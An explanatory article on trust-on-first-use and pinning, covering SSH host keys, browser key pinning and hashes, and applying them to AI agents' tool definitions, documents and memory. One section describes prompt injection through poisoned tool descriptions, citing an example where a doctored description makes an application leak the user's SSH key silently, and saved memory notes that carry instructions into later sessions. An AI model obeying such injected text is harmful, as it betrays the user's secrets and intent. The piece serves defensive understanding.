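# Trust on first use and content pinning for AI agents: SSH keys, certificate pins, lockfiles and hashes applied to memory, documents and tools

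## What do first-use trust and pinning establish?

Trust on first use is a security practice in which a program accepts an unverified key or piece of content at first contact, records it, and flags anything different that later appears under the same name. Pinning is the wider practice of storing a record, called a pin, of the key or content a program will accept in future. Both come from ordinary software, and the standard example of first-use trust is SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote machines. Both practices matter for AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out steps on a user's behalf, because agents act on a lot of material that other people can change.

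Suppose a small firm has an agent that arranges its deliveries. On Monday the agent connects to a courier's booking tool, reads the courier's web page of rates, and saves a note that parcels above 20 kilograms are cheaper to send by road. By the time it books another delivery a week later, the courier may have rewritten the tool's description and raised its rates, and the agent may have overwritten its own note while condensing its memory. An attacker could also have made any of these changes. If the agent kept a record of all three on Monday, it can detect that something changed, but it can't tell from the record whether the change is harmful or whether Monday's version deserved trust.

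### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, which in practice changes whenever the data changes. The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of almost any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Capitalizing the first letter of "hello" changes its hash from one beginning 2cf24dba to an unrelated one beginning 185f8db3. Under the *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) from NIST, the US standards agency, a hash function is secure if it is computationally infeasible to find data that produces a given hash, or two different pieces of data that produce the same hash. Such pairs must exist because there are far more possible files than 256-bit strings, but nobody can find them in practice. Anyone who has the data can compute its hash, since doing so requires no secret.

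A public key is one half of a pair that a person or machine generates together. The holder keeps the other half, the private key, secret and can give the public key to anyone. The scheme relies on nobody being able to work out the private key from the public one. A public key is only a number, and nothing in it shows that it belongs to the courier. Someone has to make that connection, and first-use trust is one of the easier ways to do it.

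A signature ties a piece of data to a key pair. The signer computes a hash of the data and combines it with the private key to produce the signature, a string of bits sent with the data. The recipient recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check the signature against it. According to NIST's project page *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. Both assurances depend on the private key staying secret, as NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) makes explicit, because anyone who steals the key can produce valid signatures.

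### First-use trust and the two kinds of pin

*Opportunistic Security* (Dukhovni, 2014) defines trust on first use as accepting and storing a key for a claimed identity without authenticating the claim. Dukhovni wrote it for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. Under trust on first use, a program looks up the claimed name in its own records. If it finds no entry, it accepts and stores whatever key the other side offers. If it finds one, it compares the stored key with the offered key, continues if they match, and warns or refuses if they differ.

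Protection therefore starts with the second contact. If an attacker hijacks the first, the program stores the wrong key and then treats the right one as a mismatch. Dukhovni also pointed out that users may struggle to tell routine key replacement from an attack. In *Perspectives*, an early paper on trust on first use from 2008, Wendlandt, Andersen and Perrig judged the practice clearly better than no protection but still open to even simple network attacks.

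Trust on first use is one way for a program to obtain a pin. The firm could instead copy the courier's key from a signed contract and install it before the agent ever connects. What the pin records is a separate choice. An identity pin records a public key *pk*, and the program accepts data *x* with signature *s* whenever Verify(*pk*, *x*, *s*) succeeds, so it accepts anything the key's holder signs. (In SSH, the server proves during the connection that it holds the key, and the program then accepts whatever that server sends.) A content pin records *h* = H(*x₀*), where H is a hash function and *x₀* is the exact bytes that somebody approved. The program accepts *x* only if H(*x*) = *h*, so it rejects any change.

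For example, the courier signs its tool definition (the name, description and input format that a tool server gives the model), and the firm approves version 1. The two kinds of pin then respond to later events as follows.

| What happens after approval | Identity pin on the courier's key | Content pin on version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The courier repairs a fault and signs version 2 | accepts | rejects |
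| The courier, or a thief with its private key, adds a hostile instruction and signs version 2 | accepts | rejects |
| Someone without the private key alters the definition | rejects | rejects |
| The courier signs the same definition with a new key | rejects | accepts |
| Someone resends version 1 after the courier has replaced it | accepts | accepts |

In the top two rows, the identity pin accepts both the repair and the attack, and the content pin rejects both. An identity pin lets whoever holds the key decide what the firm will accept in future. With a content pin the firm keeps that decision, but has to make it again every time the courier edits a sentence. In the last row the copy is old. An old signature still verifies, so neither pin shows that a copy is the current one unless the signed data includes a version number or expiry date that the program checks.

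Identity pins also depend on the security of the signature algorithm behind them. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, but the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The US National Security Agency issued an advisory the same week, from which the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the common signature scheme Ed25519, are likely broken or significantly weaker than cryptographers had thought. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that US officials said the advances pose no immediate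 and widespread threat but asked industry to move quickly. If an attacker can derive the private key from the public one, an identity pin on that key gives no protection. A content pin involves no public key, so it still works if the hash function is sound and the program did not rely on a weak signature when it fetched the pin. Moving to new algorithms means replacing many pinned keys, and a program that relies on first-use trust cannot distinguish a legitimate replacement from a key substituted by an attacker.

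### Four claims that run together

Someone who says they verified an item may mean any of four things: that it is unchanged, that it came from a given source, that it is true or harmless, or that it is allowed to direct the agent's actions. The courier's rates page illustrates how these claims differ.

If the agent hashed the page on Monday and the hash still matches a week later, the page is the one the agent read on Monday. The match establishes nothing else. It does not identify the author, because a forger can hash a forged page as easily as the courier can hash a real one. (If the courier had read the hash out over the telephone, the firm would have grounds for believing in the source, but those grounds would come from the call.) Nor does it show that the rates are right. A misprint that was there on Monday is still there under the same hash, and accurate rates can go out of date without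 the page changing. A matching hash also gives the page's instructions no authority over the agent. NIST describes hashes as a way to detect changes made since the hash was generated. Any tampering before then becomes part of the approved copy.

A valid signature also shows that someone holding the courier's private key signed the page. The courier can still sign a wrong price. It can also sign a truthful request that customers pay in advance, but the firm's agent should not pay in advance just because the request is signed. If the firm's manager changes the agent's instructions, the new text has the authority to direct the agent even though it matches no earlier hash. Establishing that an item is true requires evidence from outside the item, and its authority over the agent depends on a decision by the people the agent works for.

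*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a design that checks a tool server's identity separately from limiting what an agent may do there. It was meant to let an agent safely use Google's externally run mail, calendar and file servers. A server publishes a small signed statement, and the application running the agent checks the signature against a pinned trust root, a key it already holds, before calling any tool. This identity pin determines whether the application may deal with the server. A separate list names the tools the agent may use on that server and denies the rest. Neither the pin nor the list ensures that the text a permitted tool returns is true or harmless.

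Similar distinctions appear in work on provenance, the record of where an item came from and what it was derived from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works and distinguishes what influences an agent's decision from what supports it. A false memory entry, for example, can cause an action without supporting it. The survey also treats how a record was created and how it is protected against modification as separate attributes. Few of the works reported records that would reveal tampering. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found the works by following citations from fifteen starting points, so this finding may not hold for the whole literature.

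### What an agent reads, and why any of it may act as an instruction

Besides the user's request, an agent takes in tool definitions, tool outputs, retrieved documents and its own memory, which change in different ways. A tool definition is a short text that its publisher revises from time to time. A tool output is new at each call and can correctly differ from the last, as a delivery quotation might. A retrieved document sits on a website or in a company's files, where its owner edits it at times the agent can't predict. Memory holds what the agent chose to keep, including derived entries, which the agent wrote by summarising or combining other material. The note about 20-kilogram parcels is a derived entry that depends entirely on the courier's text but repeats none of its sentences.

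Many agents receive their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to external tools and data. Its maintainers reported on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) that the main MCP software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month in July 2026. In MCP, the host is the AI application, the clients inside it make connections, and the servers offer tools and documents. The client requests a server's list of tools, and the server returns their definitions. The host shows these to the model, which picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The client then sends the call, and the server's result goes back to the model.

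The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines a tool by its name, an optional title and icons, a description, input and output formats, and optional annotations about its behaviour. None of these fields is a hash or a signature. The list of tools may change over time, and a server that supports change notices should send one to clients that have subscribed to them. The notice doesn't include the changes, so the client has to fetch the list again to see them. Since July 2026, a server can also specify how long clients may reuse a list, such as five minutes in the specification's example. This caching reduces traffic but does not pin the list, because when the period ends the client accepts the new list without comparing it with the old one.

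System instructions, the user's request, tool descriptions and web pages all reach a language model in one stream of text. Developers mark the parts and train models to rank them, but this doesn't guarantee that a model will treat a sentence from a web page only as information. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by putting text in material the model reads that it then follows as an instruction. Tool descriptions are an especially good place for such text. According to *TRUSTDESC (2026)*, a paper on poisoned tool descriptions, applications load the descriptions into the system prompt, which sets the model's standing instructions, and the model relies on them entirely to select a tool because it cannot see the tool's code. In the paper's example, a doctored description makes the application leak the user's private SSH key without telling the user.

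Tool outputs and documents carry the same danger. In a March post on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog (2026), the maintainers advise treating anything a tool reaches outside its own domain as a possible source of untrusted content. Memory prolongs the danger, because an instruction saved in a note can act in a later session, when the page it came from is no longer in view. MCP's rules require hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but the protocol cannot enforce this itself, so it leaves enforcement to application developers. Like a pin, consent covers only what the tool's definition contained when the user approved it, and some tools change afterward.

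### Four questions for every scheme

Pinning schemes for keys, packages, web scripts, tools and memories look very different in use, but we can find out what each one protects by asking the same four questions.

1. What does the scheme fix? It may be a key, a file's exact bytes, or a description of something else. A hash of the courier's tool definition fixes the definition and leaves the courier free to change the program behind it.
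2. Who vouches for the first copy? Under trust on first use, nobody does. In other schemes it may be a publisher's signature, a reviewer who read the text, or a public record that many parties can compare.
3. Who decides when the item changes? With an identity pin the key's holder decides. With a content pin somebody must inspect each new version, and if that somebody is a user who sees ten harmless warnings a week, the eleventh will probably get the same click.
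4. How does anyone withdraw a mistaken pin? Withdrawal means making a pin or a stored record stop having effect. Someone has to learn of the mistake, reach every copy of the pin, and deal with whatever the agent has already derived from the bad item. Deleting Monday's hash of the rates page stops the agent from insisting on the old page, but the note about 20-kilogram parcels stays in its memory and goes on sending parcels by road.

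## Does remembering a server's first key protect SSH users?

SSH lets people run commands on a remote machine or upload code to it over an encrypted connection. Encryption only helps if the remote machine is the right one, so each server has its own key pair, whose public half is called the host key. Most users have no independent source for that key, so they accept the one the server offers and rely on their SSH program to remember it. Many connections depend on this habit. *Oh SSH-it, what's my fingerprint?* (Neef and Wisiol, 2022) cites a count of nearly 21 million SSH services on the internet in May 2022.

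### Three outcomes of a connection

The client (the SSH program on the user's machine) and the server first exchange lists of supported algorithms. The server then sends its host key and a signature proving that it holds the matching private key. The client looks up the server's name in known_hosts, a text file of the names and keys it has accepted before, and the result determines what it does next.

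- If the file lists the same key under that name, the client connects without showing any message.
- If the file has no entry for the name, OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, shows the key's fingerprint (its hash in printable form). It warns that it cannot establish the host's authenticity and asks whether to continue. If the user types "yes", the client stores the key.
- If the file lists a different key, OpenSSH prints a banner in capitals, with the line "IT IS POSSIBLE THAT SOMEONE IS DOING SOMETHING NASTY!", and breaks off the connection. To get in, the user has to delete or replace the old entry.

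The danger is a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone on the network impersonates the server using their own key. A user who accepts that key and types a password gives the attacker the password. Hennig, Neef and Mayer cite a scan in *Fix it* in which more than 65% of the SSH servers reachable from the internet allowed password logins. Users who log in with a key pair are less exposed because their signature is valid only for that session, but they may still send files or commands to the wrong machine.

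Wendlandt and colleagues identified two weaknesses in trust on first use. The user accepts the first key without checking it, so anyone on the path to the server or on the same wireless network can replace it. When the key later changes, the user has to judge without help whether the change is legitimate. A user who assumes that all changes are legitimate gets no protection from the stored key.

### Do users check?

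*Do Users Verify SSH Keys?* (Gutmann, 2011) answers its title question with a one-word abstract, "No." Gutmann had wanted to test whether people would notice a false key whose fingerprint resembled the real one. An attacker can generate keys until one has a fingerprint that matches the real one where people look. In Gutmann's example, both fingerprints begin with 86:9c:cc and end in d7, but most of the digits in between differ.

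Gutmann asked IT support staff at two large organisations with several thousand computer-literate users how many people had called or emailed over the past several years to verify a server's key when it changed. The staff could not recall any case or find a record of one. Gutmann dropped his experiment with lookalike fingerprints because it could not produce a result worse than zero.

This is weak evidence for such a firm answer. Nobody observed users when they saw a warning. The inquiry relied on the memory and records of support staff, so it would have missed any user who compared the fingerprint with a colleague's copy instead of contacting support. Gutmann also doesn't report how many keys had changed, so we can't tell how many chances users had to check. The inquiry does make it likely that calls to the help desk were rare in those two places.

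Later papers often repeat the finding without testing it again. Ylonen (2019), in *SSH Key Management Challenges and Requirements*, agrees with Gutmann from personal experience. Ylonen invented SSH and has worked with dozens of large enterprises, so the opinion carries some weight, but it is still an impression. Neef and Wisiol describe the evidence as anecdotal and cite Gutmann for it.

*SSH-Passkeys* (Kayali, Schmitt and Roesner, 2025) reports a controlled study of 40 computer science students in Germany and the United States, half of whom were asked to set up an SSH key pair for logging in to a server. Only 2 of those 20 finished in time without a critical error, such as leaking the private key. Another 14 thought they had succeeded when they hadn't. The paper classes failure to verify the host's fingerprint as a lesser error and gives no separate rate for it, so it doesn't show how often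 people skip that check. It does show that technically trained people make serious mistakes with SSH keys and misjudge their own performance, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people whether they check fingerprints.

Users also have an understandable reason to dismiss warnings. Stanford RCpedia's *What is a "man-in-the-middle" warning?* lists maintenance, upgrades and reconfiguration among the causes of a changed key. Ylonen estimates that an organisation with 100,000 servers easily reinstalls 2,000 of them a day, usually with new host keys. At that rate a server's key changes every 50 days on average, and someone who regularly logs in to ten servers would see a changed key about every five days. Nearly all of those warnings would be false alarms, so users could get into the habit of dismissing them. Approval prompts in AI tools create a similar habit. Some administrators avoid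 the warnings by reusing keys. Ylonen saw one technically skilled organisation with 30,000 machines sharing a single host key, so anyone who stole the key from one machine could impersonate all the others.

### Making a substituted key look new

An attacker who arrives after the first connection should set off the client's loud warning about a changed key. Gutmann describes a tool called ssharpd that avoided this warning. SSH then had two protocol versions, each with its own host keys. The tool intercepted a connection and reported a different protocol version from the one the real server used. The client had no stored key for that version, so it treated the server as new and showed only the mild first-contact question. A user who had been connecting to that server for years could then accept the attacker's key by answering "yes", even though the client had the real server's key stored.

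The same trick worked with key types. A server usually holds several host keys for different signature schemes, such as RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519, and a client may have stored only one. In *Potential SSH2 exploit*, a January 2002 exchange on OpenSSH's developer list, Gonyou (2002) replied to a colleague who had noticed that the client recorded a server's RSA key and ignored its DSA key. An attacker could offer a key of the type the client lacked, and it would look new.

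OpenSSH's developers responded by changing the client in two ways. It now adds a line to the mild prompt when it already holds another type of key for the same server, as a bug report from the Unix-like operating system DragonFly BSD shows. It also puts the type it has stored at the top of the list of key types it sends to the server, so that an honest server will answer with a key the client can check.

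Red Hat's *OpenSSH's CVE-2020-14145* explains that an attacker who sees that ordering can estimate whether a client already holds a key for the server. If the list is in the default order, the client is probably connecting for the first time, and the attacker can attack. If the order has changed, the attacker can leave the connection alone to avoid triggering a warning. OpenSSH's developers kept the ordering because without it, clients that had already stored a good key would more often have to accept a new one of a different type, which would expose them to the original trick. Red Hat recommends giving clients the right keys before they first connect.

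### GitHub's new key looked like an attack

In March 2023 GitHub discovered that its private RSA host key had briefly appeared in a public repository. According to GitHub's *We updated our RSA SSH host key* (2023), the company replaced the key at about 05:00 UTC on 24 March and had no reason to believe that anyone had abused the old one. Clients that relied on the old RSA key showed the capital-letter banner and refused to connect, while those that relied on GitHub's ECDSA or Ed25519 keys were unaffected.

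The banner appeared when the client met GitHub's new, safe key. If someone had copied the leaked key and posed as GitHub, a client that still had the old key in its known_hosts file would have connected without warning. A pin on a stolen key leaves users open to impersonation until they remove it, and the only sign that they should remove this one was a banner that warned of a possible attack.

Some people did investigate. In *github changed ssh key?*, a Perl developer asked colleagues whether GitHub had changed its key or the warning was genuine, and Mottram (2023) replied with a link to the company's announcement. In a reader discussion on the Linux news site LWN, *We need better support for SSH host certificates* (2023), zdzichu (2023) described a developer who took a screenshot, alerted the security team and disconnected the computer. These anecdotes show that "nobody checks" is too strong,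 though GitHub is a famous company with a prominent blog. In the same discussion, Vipketsh (2023) pointed out that smaller sites often post no explanation, and that a user who detects interception by an employer or internet provider can do little about it. Another reader answered that such a user can still stop using the service, or keep using it knowing it is not secure.

Unattended programs could not investigate the changed key. In EPICS's mailing-list thread *GitHub's new rsa ssh host-key* (2023), a developer at Argonne National Laboratory reported more than 100 emails about failed automatic jobs. LWN's readers found that GitHub's suggested cleanup command left old records stored under IP addresses and deleted Ed25519 keys that were still valid. GitHub also had to repair its automation component for fetching code. Users who followed a version label of that component received the repair,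 but those who had fixed it to an exact commit, a content pin, had to update by hand.

OpenSSH has had a less disruptive way to change host keys since 2015. After a client has verified one of a server's keys, the server can send it the rest, and the client adds them to known_hosts. A client that had learned GitHub's Ed25519 key this way could have kept using it when GitHub withdrew its RSA key. The feature helped little because of two default settings, according to OpenSSH developer Damien Miller (Miller (2024), in *[RFC] Preferentially TOFU certificate authorities rather than host keys*). The client used to record each server under both its name and its IP address, and it switched the update off when it found one key under several names. Together, these defaults disabled the feature for many of the people who needed it.

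If Valsorda's reading of the December 2026 advisory is right, the ECDSA and Ed25519 keys that GitHub's unaffected users relied on will need replacing too. Haque, Vinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Study of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in SSH Infrastructure*, scanned 1.52 million hosts and found that 45.2% of those on SSH's standard port supported post-quantum cryptography. But the algorithms they name, ML-KEM and Streamlined NTRU Prime, set up a session's encryption key and don't make signatures, so they can't replace host keys.

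### Asking network notaries

Wendlandt and colleagues built Perspectives, a system that gives users more evidence about a server's key than their own machine can collect. Servers called notaries, placed in different parts of the internet, regularly connect to SSH servers and record which key each one offered and when. If a client has no stored key for a server, or the offered key conflicts with the stored one, it fetches signed records from several notaries and compares them with the offered key.

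The client can use those records to judge a key by its quorum and quorum duration. Suppose the client consults *n* notaries and sets a threshold *q*. A key *K* has quorum at time *t* if at least *q* of the *n* notaries report that *K* was the server's key at time *t*. *K* has a quorum duration of *d* at time *t* if it had quorum at every moment from *t* − *d* to *t*. Requiring quorum protects against an attacker who controls only part of the network. Requiring a minimum quorum duration also protects against an attacker who controls all of it for a short time.

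For example, with five notaries, a threshold of four and a required duration of seven days, the client accepts an unfamiliar key only if at least four notaries have seen it without interruption for the past week.

| Situation | What the notaries' records show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker on a café's wireless network offers a false key | all five have seen the real key | attack fails |
| The same attacker also controls one notary | one vouches for the false key | attack fails |
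| The attacker blocks all the notaries' replies | nothing | attack fails, and the user can't connect |
| An attacker intercepts all traffic near the server for three days | all five have seen the false key, for three days | attack fails |
| The same interception lasts eight days | all five have seen the false key, for eight days | attack succeeds |
| Two notaries are offline and the server is honest | three have seen the real key for years | honest server refused |
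| An honest server went online three days ago | all five have seen its key, for three days | honest server refused |
| An honest server replaced its key yesterday | all five have seen the new key, for one day | honest server refused |

An honest server that replaced its key three days ago leaves the same record as one that an attacker has been intercepting for three days, so no required duration can separate them. Requiring one day would accept both keys, and requiring seven days rejects both. A waiting period for newly published software packages involves the same trade-off. Raising the number of notaries that must agree to five would make it harder to get a false key accepted, but a single notary's failure would then block honest servers. Wendlandt and colleagues suggested consulting 4 to 10 notaries, because most attacks happen near the client or near the server. A few honest notaries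 are enough to expose an attack near the client, while in an attack near the server all notaries see the same false key, so adding more would not help.

An attacker who controls the café network and four of the notaries could reach the threshold. The design has notaries keep copies of each other's records so that these four can't invent a long history for a false key, and the attacker would still have to wait out the week. Wendlandt and colleagues left this feature out of their working version because one trusted organisation ran all the notaries.

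Under the seven-day rule, clients would have refused GitHub's new RSA key until 31 March. A client with the leaked key on file would not have consulted the notaries about an impostor using it, because the key matched its record. The researchers used their modified client for nearly a year and found it helpful on public wireless networks and after key changes. Ylonen, writing eleven years later, had not come across any deployment.

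### Fingerprints in DNS and SSH certificates

Administrators can also publish a server's key fingerprint in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates internet names into numerical addresses. The record type for this, SSHFP, gives the type of host key, the type of hash and the fingerprint. The client checks the key it receives against the SSHFP records for the server's name. If they match, it doesn't need to ask the user, even at first contact, provided that the record is genuine. Verifying this requires DNSSEC, an extension that adds signatures to DNS answers. Without it, an attacker who can substitute the key can often substitute the record too.

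Few administrators publish their servers' key fingerprints in DNS as SSHFP records. Neef and Wisiol queried a list of a million popular domain names and got usable answers for 953,147. Of these, 105 had SSHFP records, and only 28 had records that matched the server's key and were protected by DNSSEC. A wider search of 136.5 million names from public logs of web certificates found records on 17,672, about 1 in 7,700. Many of these names have no SSH server behind them, and the scan could not reach records inside private networks, so the share of SSH servers with records may be somewhat higher. Hennig and colleagues later found records on 10,462 of 26.5 million German subdomains, or 0.04%. They reached an SSH server at 3,267 of these, and half of those had a mismatched fingerprint or lacked DNSSEC. After the researchers wrote to 518 domain owners about these faults, 27% fixed them.

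OpenSSH's default settings are part of the explanation, because the client checks DNS only if the user turns the option on. Readers of APNIC's *Improving SSH's security with SSHFP DNS records* (2022) also reported that year that two large DNS providers did not support SSHFP records.

With SSH certificates, the client pins the identity of a certificate authority instead of each server's key. The authority, usually run by the organisation that owns the servers, signs a statement that a given host key belongs to a given server name. The client stores the authority's public key and accepts any host key that the authority has certified for the name, so an administrator can replace a server's key and certificate without any user seeing a warning. In 2019, Ylonen found OpenSSH's certificates promising but had not seen them in wide use, mostly for lack of good tools to issue and distribute them,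 though this was one well-placed observer's report rather than a count of deployments.

*Making SSH host certificates more usable* (2023), by the security developer Matthew Garrett (mjg59), describes code he wrote to apply trust on first use to the certificate authority. When a client first connected to a server with a certificate, it would store the authority's key instead of the host key. GitHub could then have changed its host key without users noticing. Garrett notes that a thief with the old host key could also obtain its certificate, which is not secret, and use both until the certificate expired. The owner can issue certificates that last only about 24 hours, which requires a very reliable issuing system, or send clients a signed list of withdrawn certificates. But a client receives that list only when it reaches the real server, so a thief who intercepts the next connection can leave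 it out. When Garrett proposed the idea to OpenSSH's developers in 2024, Miller called it intriguing but wanted to think through the consequences of trusting an authority at first contact.

### What SSH replaced

Before SSH, administrators commonly used Telnet, which sends everything unencrypted, including passwords. Anyone able to read the traffic could collect passwords without altering it or leaving a trace. SSH prevents this even when the user doesn't check the server's first key, because an attacker has to intercept the connection and substitute a key. An attacker who misses the first connection will trigger the changed-key warning unless they find a way around it. Even an attacker who succeeds on the first connection must keep intercepting later ones, because the client will detect a mismatch the first time it reaches the real server.

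Stronger guarantees would have required someone to verify each server owner's identity, and Wendlandt and colleagues regard the cost of such a system as a substantial barrier to replacing Telnet. No key infrastructure existed for ordinary servers when SSH appeared in 1995, and Ylonen says trust on first use made it easy for individuals to adopt SSH on their own. Ylonen judges that it works well for technically skilled users of a small and stable set of machines, but offers little security in large, constantly changing networks. Kayali and colleagues say that certificate authorities like those websites use are still a poor fit for SSH, because SSH has to work on networks cut off from the internet and one server may have several names.

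Another reader in the LWN discussion defended first-use trust as much simpler than certificates and just as good in practice. This reader thought the real problem was that nothing automatically withdraws an accepted key once it should no longer be trusted.

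## Why did browsers give up public key pinning?

Unlike most SSH servers, websites have a third party that vouches for their keys at first contact. A certificate authority checks who controls a domain name before it signs a certificate for the site's key. Authorities usually sign with an intermediate key, which their main key, the root, has certified. The browser checks the chain from the site's certificate through the intermediate to a root it already trusts. If every signature verifies, the browser connects without asking the user anything.

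In Qualys' *Is HTTP Public Key Pinning Dead?* (2016), the security researcher Ivan Ristić counted hundreds of authorities that could each issue a certificate for any website without the owner's permission. A site's safety therefore depends on authorities its owner has never dealt with. Ristić thought the system worked rather well because incidents were rare, but not well enough for high-profile sites. Key pinning was meant to let those sites name the few keys that browsers should accept for them.

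### Pins built into Chrome

Google first pinned keys for its own sites. From version 13, in 2011, Chrome contained a list of keys for most Google addresses and refused any certificate chain that did not include one of those keys. The keys belonged to Google's own intermediate authority and to Verisign, Equifax and GeoTrust. According to ImperialViolet's *Public key pinning* (2011), a post by the Google engineer Adam Langley, the pins were hashes of public keys because authorities often reissue a certificate with the same key and a new expiry date. If Chrome had pinned a hash of the whole certificate, it would have rejected the reissued copy. The one exception was that an authority someone had installed on the machine by hand overrode the pins, so that company filters and antivirus products that read encrypted traffic would keep working.

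Within months the pins exposed a large attack. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the Dutch government, reconstructs it. An intruder entered the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, on 17 June 2011 and issued a first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew of and believed it had contained the break-in. But it had missed one for Google's addresses, which an attacker used for weeks to impersonate Google. Browsers at about 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, checked with DigiNotar whether that certificate was still valid. This is only a rough count of the victims, because several people can share an address and some old browsers skip the check.

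Browsers trusted DigiNotar as an authority, so those other than Chrome accepted the certificate. One user under attack posted a screenshot of Chrome's refusal, which uncovered the whole affair, according to Palmer's mailing list post *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail* (2011). Chrome gave the user no way to click past the error, so the attacker could block access to Google but could not read the user's mail. This protected only people who had Chrome, and Iranian readers complained in the comments under Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) that American sanctions kept them from downloading it.

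Another case showed how few sites had this protection. In March 2015 Google learned that MCS Holdings, a company with an intermediate certificate from the Chinese certificate authority CNNIC, had put the certificate's private key in a device that impersonates websites to read traffic. Langley (2015), in *Maintaining digital certificate security*, wrote that the pins built into desktop Chrome and recent versions of Firefox would have made them reject the false Google certificates. He thought false certificates for other sites probably existed, and most sites had no pins.

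In the DigiNotar discussion, Langley (2011) called built-in pins a "crappy, dangerous solution" that was possible only because Google could push a correction to nearly every copy of Chrome very quickly. Stark (2022), in *Changes to Chromium's public key pinning implementation*, explains that a copy of the pin list more than ten weeks old also "fails open", meaning that the browser stops enforcing it, so that a bad pin cannot break a browser forever. Google accepted the risk that an attacker could disable a browser's pins by keeping it from updating for ten weeks.

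### Pins set by the website

Adding a site to Chrome's list meant asking a Google engineer, and by 2017 the list held only about ten organisations. HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP) was meant to let any site set its own pins. *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP* (Evans, Palmer and Sleevi, 2015) defined it as a header, a line of information that a server sends with a page. The header lists pins, each the SHA-256 hash of a public key, and gives a lifetime in seconds called max-age. The site's owner can extend the pins to all subdomains and give an address for browsers to report failures to.

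Let *C* be the set of hashes of the keys in the chain that the browser has just verified, and *P* the set of pins in the header. The browser stores *P* only if two conditions hold:

- *C* ∩ *P* is not empty, so at least one pin matches a key now in use.
- *P* \ *C* is not empty, so at least one pin matches no key now in use.

The second condition forces the owner to include a backup pin, the hash of a spare key that the owner should keep offline in case the main key is lost or stolen. On the next visit, before requesting any page, the browser computes the hashes *C′* of the chain it receives and continues only if *C′* ∩ *P* is not empty. If the check succeeds, the pins in the new header replace the old ones and the lifetime starts again.

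HPKP relied on trust on first use, so an attacker who intercepted a browser's first visit to a site could pin the browser to the attacker's own keys. This required a certificate from a trusted authority, which an attacker intercepting a first SSH connection does not need.

Site owners also had to decide which key in the chain to pin. Pinning the site's own key protects against mistakes by any authority, but the site then depends on never losing that key. Pinning an authority's key lets the site change its own keys freely, as SSH certificates do, but doesn't protect against that authority's mistakes. Ristić favoured pinning two or three authorities, which still excludes hundreds of others.

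### Four days without returning readers

Smashing Magazine, a website for web designers and developers, became unavailable to most visitors between 21 and 25 October 2016. Biilmann, in *Be Afraid Of HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP)*, published the headers from before and after. The letters below stand for the hashes in those headers.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Key in the site's certificate | A | D |
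| Pins in the header | A, B, C | D, B, C |
| Lifetime of the pins | one year | one year |

The magazine's certificate was about to expire, so its staff created a new one with a new key, D, and replaced A with D in the header. The browser of anyone who had visited in September would accept only A, B or C until the following September, so it broke off the connection when it received a certificate with key D. The header listing D came with the page, which the browser never requested. The browsers of first-time readers stored D, B and C and connected normally.

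The magazine could not go back to its old certificate, which had expired. The compulsory backup pin was meant for this situation, but it helps only if the owner has kept the spare private key and uses it for the replacement certificate. Because a pin records a key and not a certificate, the magazine could still get a new certificate for the old key A, and Biilmann promised a second article on how to do so.

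To change keys safely, the owner has to announce the new key long before using it. If the new pin first appears in the header on day *T* and pins have a lifetime of *L*, browsers that visit after *T* store the new pin, and the old pins in all other browsers expire by *T* + *L*. After that, no browser holds live pins that exclude the new key. Smashing Magazine would have had to announce D in October 2015, a year ahead. Evans and colleagues suggested that browsers cap lifetimes at about 60 days, which cuts the wait to two months, but a reader who visits less often than that gets no protection, because every visit counts as the first.

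### Hostile pinning

An attacker with a valid certificate for a site could also send the pinning header. Evans and colleagues called this hostile pinning and noted that it could be done by attackers who trick an authority into issuing a certificate or by former owners of the domain. Security researchers Bryant Zadegan and Ryan Lester presented an extortion scheme based on it, which they called RansomPKP, at the Black Hat and DEF CON conferences in 2016.

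Suppose an intruder controls a shop's web server from Friday to Sunday and sends visitors a header that pins keys only the intruder holds. On Monday the owner cleans the server and installs a new certificate. Without pinning, this would have fixed the problem. With it, every browser that visited over the weekend refuses to connect to the shop until the pins expire, and the intruder can offer to sell the owner a key that those browsers accept. When a pin keeps a bad first copy in force after the owner has corrected the source, the effect is called entrenchment.

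A shop that had never heard of HPKP could still be attacked through it, because its visitors' browsers supported it. If the shop had already pinned its own keys, browsers holding those pins would reject an attacker's fraudulent certificate. But an intruder on the server itself could serve the genuine certificate and replace the pins. Early drafts of the standard required browsers to observe a site's pins for a period before fully enforcing them, which would have made a weekend's control of the site less useful to an attacker. The working group dropped the rule, and Ristić thought this was probably because nobody was sure how to judge whether a site's pins had been continuous.

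Nobody seems to have carried out the attack. In *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, the notice proposing that Chrome drop HPKP, Palmer (2017) knew of no confirmed or rumoured case. Scott Helme, a British security researcher who had spent years helping sites deploy HPKP, agreed in *The death knell for HPKP* that no ransom attack had appeared, though many sites had locked out their own visitors. He was more worried about an attack on many sites at once. Several domain names used to run the .io top-level domain had recently come up for sale. A researcher noticed in time, but a malicious buyer could have redirected .io sites, obtained certificates for them and automatically pinned visitors' browsers to keys the buyer controlled.

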